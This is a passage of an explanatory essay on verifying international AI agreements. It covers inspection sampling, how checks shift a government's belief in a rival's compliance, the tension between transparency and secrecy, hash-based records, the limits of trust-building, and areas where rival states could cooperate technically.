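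Factories would need inspectors as well. Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. This sampling would protect mainly against large-scale tampering. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would be 99% for 5,000 devices and 10% for 100.

Whoever controls a processor that can block a chip has power over the chip's users. A government might reasonably fear that a rival would use this power to shut down hospitals or military systems. Requiring several parties to approve any order to block a chip is one safeguard, but it could delay action against a real violation.

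### How a check changes belief

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is complying with a limit on training. Its trust threshold is two thirds, so it is not confident enough to hold back. It then runs a check that catches 80% of violations and gives a false alarm for 5% of parties that comply. The table shows the expected results for 100 such cases.

| | Clean result | Alarm | Total |
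|---|---|---|---|
| Rival complies | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Rival violates | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The rival is complying in 57 of the 65 cases with a clean result, so a clean result raises the government's belief that the rival is complying to about 0.88, well above the threshold. The rival is complying in only 3 of the 35 cases with an alarm, so an alarm lowers that belief to about 0.09.

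But this calculation assumes the check covers every place where a violation could occur. Suppose half of all violators would use undeclared sites, which inspectors never visit, and so would always get a clean result. A clean result then raises the belief only to 0.70. If three quarters would, the belief rises only to 0.64, and the government should still not hold back. Finding undeclared chips may therefore matter more than improving checks on declared ones.

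A clean result also goes out of date. If a complying rival has a 3% chance each month of deciding to stop complying, 0.88 confidence that it is complying falls to about 0.65 after ten months without another check. A second clean result from the same method doesn't help much either, because the method will probably miss whatever it missed the first time.

### When inspection exposes secrets

Inspections can harm the inspected side even when it is complying with an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this explains why arms control is so rare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises their argument that the transparency needed to assure others of compliance can threaten a state's security. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to reassure one side without exposing the other too much.

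Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government, and it would lose 60 if a rival got its best model. If an adequate inspection has a 20% chance of leaking the model, the expected loss is 12, so even a government that intends to comply should refuse. If better methods cut the chance of a leak to 5%, the expected loss is 3 and the agreement becomes worthwhile.

Secrecy has blocked agreements before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed over how many inspections each country would allow per year. The United States wanted seven, while the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where detection was hardest.

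AI agreements may be harder to verify than missile agreements because a rival could use a stolen model immediately, whereas inspectors cannot take away the missiles they see. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

One technical approach is to collect less information. Verifying network limits requires only a record of how much data moves between chips, and location checks reveal only a chip's approximate location. But collecting little information also limits what a check can verify.

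A second reply is to leave the records with the inspected side. In the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, network taps record what the chips do, but inspectors receive only *hashes* of the records. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Nobody can practically recover the file from its hash, but any change to the file produces a different hash. If inspectors later ask to test some of the records, they can use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar system that needs no processor that both sides trust. It estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would help check the declared use of known data centres, but it is not designed to find undeclared ones.

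The third reply is to replace human inspectors with machines. Both sides would guard a secure computer that takes in the developer's model and releases only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". This works well for a fixed test, but when a result is unclear, inspectors need to ask further questions, and each answer reveals a little more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually ask these questions, since their operators could erase what the auditors had learned, but it is unclear when such auditors will be reliable enough.

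These methods make agreements on commercial data centres more plausible. They help less with secret military projects, where a government may refuse to let any foreign device into the building. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions about splitting optical signals and producing enough devices, and recommends starting with a demonstration on chips used only to answer users' queries.

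### Whether verification replaces trust

*If you can't trust then verify* argues that two adversaries can make a deal even if they don't trust each other at all, provided that the checks are designed for distrust from the start. The earlier calculation partly supports this, because it shows that better checks can make up for less trust, at least for activities that the checks cover. To reach the threshold of two thirds after a clean result, a government that starts with a belief of 0.6 needs a check that catches about 29% of violations, while one that starts at 0.3 needs a check that catches about 80%.

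Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification also builds trust. Amodo builds verification prototypes, so it has an interest in this view. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board likewise includes international trust among the possible benefits of verification.

Verification can clearly build confidence that a rival is complying, but it is less clear whether it can build trust in Kydd's sense, the belief that the rival would cooperate without fear of punishment. Suppose the initial 0.6 belief in compliance combines a 0.3 chance that the rival would comply even without inspections and a 0.3 chance that it complies only because of them. After a clean result, belief in compliance rises to 0.88, but the chance that the rival would comply without inspections rises only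 to 0.44. Even an endless series of clean results could not raise that chance above 0.5, because both kinds of rival pass every inspection. If inspections were so good that every rival complied, a state would learn nothing about its rival's intentions from a clean result.

A developer's decision to accept inspections may itself signal good intentions, because a developer that plans to cheat has more to lose from opening its data centres than an honest one. But a developer that refuses may be protecting its secrets. Inspection methods that protect those secrets therefore matter for trust as well as for compliance, because they remove this innocent explanation and make refusal evidence of bad intentions.

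Trust could also grow if the parties gradually inspected each other less and each continued to comply, although partners in the Heidelberg experiment began to cheat as checks became rarer. If checks were automatic, such as hourly reports between two states' chips, the states might have little reason to reduce them. Reduced monitoring would then no longer be a usable measure of trust between them.

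So far, the argument that verification replaces trust has better support than the argument that it builds trust, but only for large, declared projects. No rival states have yet used these methods on each other's AI.

### The trust that verification needs

Even with verification, each side must trust the equipment to report accurately and do nothing else. Joint design, duplicate processors and random samples reduce how much trust is needed.

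Each side must also trust the inspectors. A government may suspect that a rival's inspectors will do more than inspect, so a neutral body might be more acceptable. But a new neutral body would take time to set up and would have no intelligence agencies of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to interview staff. Wheeler's argument about Gorbachev applies here, since a government that expects a rival to abuse access will not let the inspectors in.

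The parties also need to expect a sensible response to an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a check every month, even an honest party has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If a single alarm ended the agreement, few agreements would last. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. An honest party has to believe that its rival will follow these steps rather than use the first false alarm as an excuse to leave. Investigators would also have to establish whether a government had ordered a violation or a company had acted alone.

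The response to a violation must come early enough to matter. Gan models an agreement between a leader and a follower who both pause development while their computing power continues to grow. In an illustrative example, a follower that breaks the pause at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. A follower that breaks it after two years needs less than six, because by then it has far more chips. The leader therefore has to monitor more and more closely, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast AI develops, but the shrinking catch-up time is a reason to plan for stronger inspections over time. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the risk of exposing secrets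 could shorten the agreement further.

### Technical work that rivals could share

Rivals are more likely to trust verification equipment if they helped to develop it. But the Oxford-led study *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers in joint research: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

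They judge two areas to be less challenging for rivals:

- *Verification methods* mostly confirm claims that a developer has already made, so research on them is unlikely to make AI more capable. The main danger is that one side builds in a hidden flaw. Developing the methods in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce that danger.
- *Shared protocols*, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents, mostly write down what both sides know already. The danger is more political, since countries often use international standards to favour their own companies.

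Shared infrastructure and joint safety evaluations are more difficult because computers and software for safety research can also help build more capable models, and tests for biological or nuclear dangers may involve state secrets. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against joint work in these areas. They compare only the risks of each area, not its benefits, so the safest area may not be the most useful.

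The United States and China could start joint work on incident standards immediately, since they have agreed on an incident channel but have not publicly defined an incident. They could agree on a definition without giving each other access to their data centres. Joint tests of network limits or taps would be a natural next step, and the two countries could run them on a small, purpose-built cluster that holds no secret models.
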